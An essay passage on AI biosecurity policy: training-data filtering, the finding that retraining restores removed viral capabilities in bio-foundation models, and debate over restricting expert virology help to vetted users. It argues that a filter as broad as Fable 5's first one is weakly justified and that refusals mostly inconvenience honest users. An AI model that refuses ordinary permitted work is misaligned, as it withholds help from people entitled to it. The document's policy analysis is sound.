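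In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. The filtering worked better as models grew. For their largest model, reaching the same level in medicine as without the filter would have taken about 7,000 times as much computation. But that model was still far smaller than commercial models, so the trend may not continue at larger sizes.

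Wei, Che and colleagues reported a less encouraging result in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025). They studied models trained on biological sequences, whose developers had left out some viral data, and found that further training could quickly restore part of the missing ability. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, which was about models trained on ordinary text. But it shows that developers can't assume leaving data out has worked until someone has tried hard to retrain the model and tested the result.

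Filtering training data could work better for tacit knowledge than for published facts, because an agent can look up a fact that its training left out but not know-how that no single document contains. But a developer has to find that know-how before removing it, and much of it is in forum posts and theses that look harmless. Removing all of them would also make the model worse at ordinary biology. Filtering therefore seems more promising for specialised troubleshooting than for the basic skills that every laboratory shares.

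### The case for restriction and its critics

SecureBio, which helped create the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), argues that developers should treat a model's ability to give expert-level help as dual-use, meaning that it can serve good or harmful ends. In its proposal, public models would not give expert guidance on the methods most likely to cause mass harm, but legitimate researchers and institutions could still get it under additional oversight.

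AI Frontiers proposes that providers apply filters to every new account and remove them after vetting the user. It also recommends that developers give only vetted people access to agents with expert virology skills, and that they build safeguards before tests show a need for them. Because only a few hundred people come from leading virology programmes but hundreds of millions use chatbots, it concludes that public access raises the risk "by orders of magnitude".

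That conclusion assumes everyone with an account has a virologist's skills. Active Site's novices had access to leading models without safety filters, and only 5 per cent completed the core tasks. But the proposal doesn't depend on the exaggerated figure. Even a modest reduction in risk could justify a filter that covers only a small set of specialised methods, if the people who need them can get approval quickly. The argument is much weaker for a filter as broad as Fable 5's first one.

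Others argue that only the risk a model adds beyond that of existing tools should count. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made this case for open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They asked analysts to compare a model with the internet and with closed models, and to consider how well existing defences would cope. They found that most research at the time had not shown how much risk open models added. The comparison is useful because refusing a request mostly inconveniences honest users if a novice can already download a model that gives the same answer.

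The argument is less convincing when the existing tool is another hosted model. If two companies offer equally dangerous chatbots, each can say that its own adds no risk because the other is available, yet the risk would fall if both added filters. It is more reasonable to count open-weight models as existing tools, because nobody can withdraw them. For the same reason, the first developer to release an open-weight model with a dangerous ability changes the comparison for all later developers, and should need stronger evidence than a company that can correct a mistake after release.

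Researchers and defenders benefit from wide access, and their work also reduces the risk. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) argues that defenders need advanced tools before attackers use similar ones at scale. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* makes the same case for people who prevent and detect biological threats, saying AI "should meaningfully advantage those defenders". This is a good argument for fast and generous vetting, but it supports unrestricted public access only where defenders are too numerous or scattered to vet.

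The companies that vet applicants have their own interests. Fortune reports that OpenAI sees defensive security sales as a critical source of revenue. Anthropic has built a laboratory and intends to start drug programmes, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, although a spokesperson said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery. Its head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, says the company is "always balancing" faster medical progress against risk. A company that develops drugs while deciding which other biologists may use its best model could end up vetting its competitors. Anthropic developed its biology scheme with the US government, which may help, but applicants would have more reason to trust the decisions if someone without a stake in the research reviewed them.
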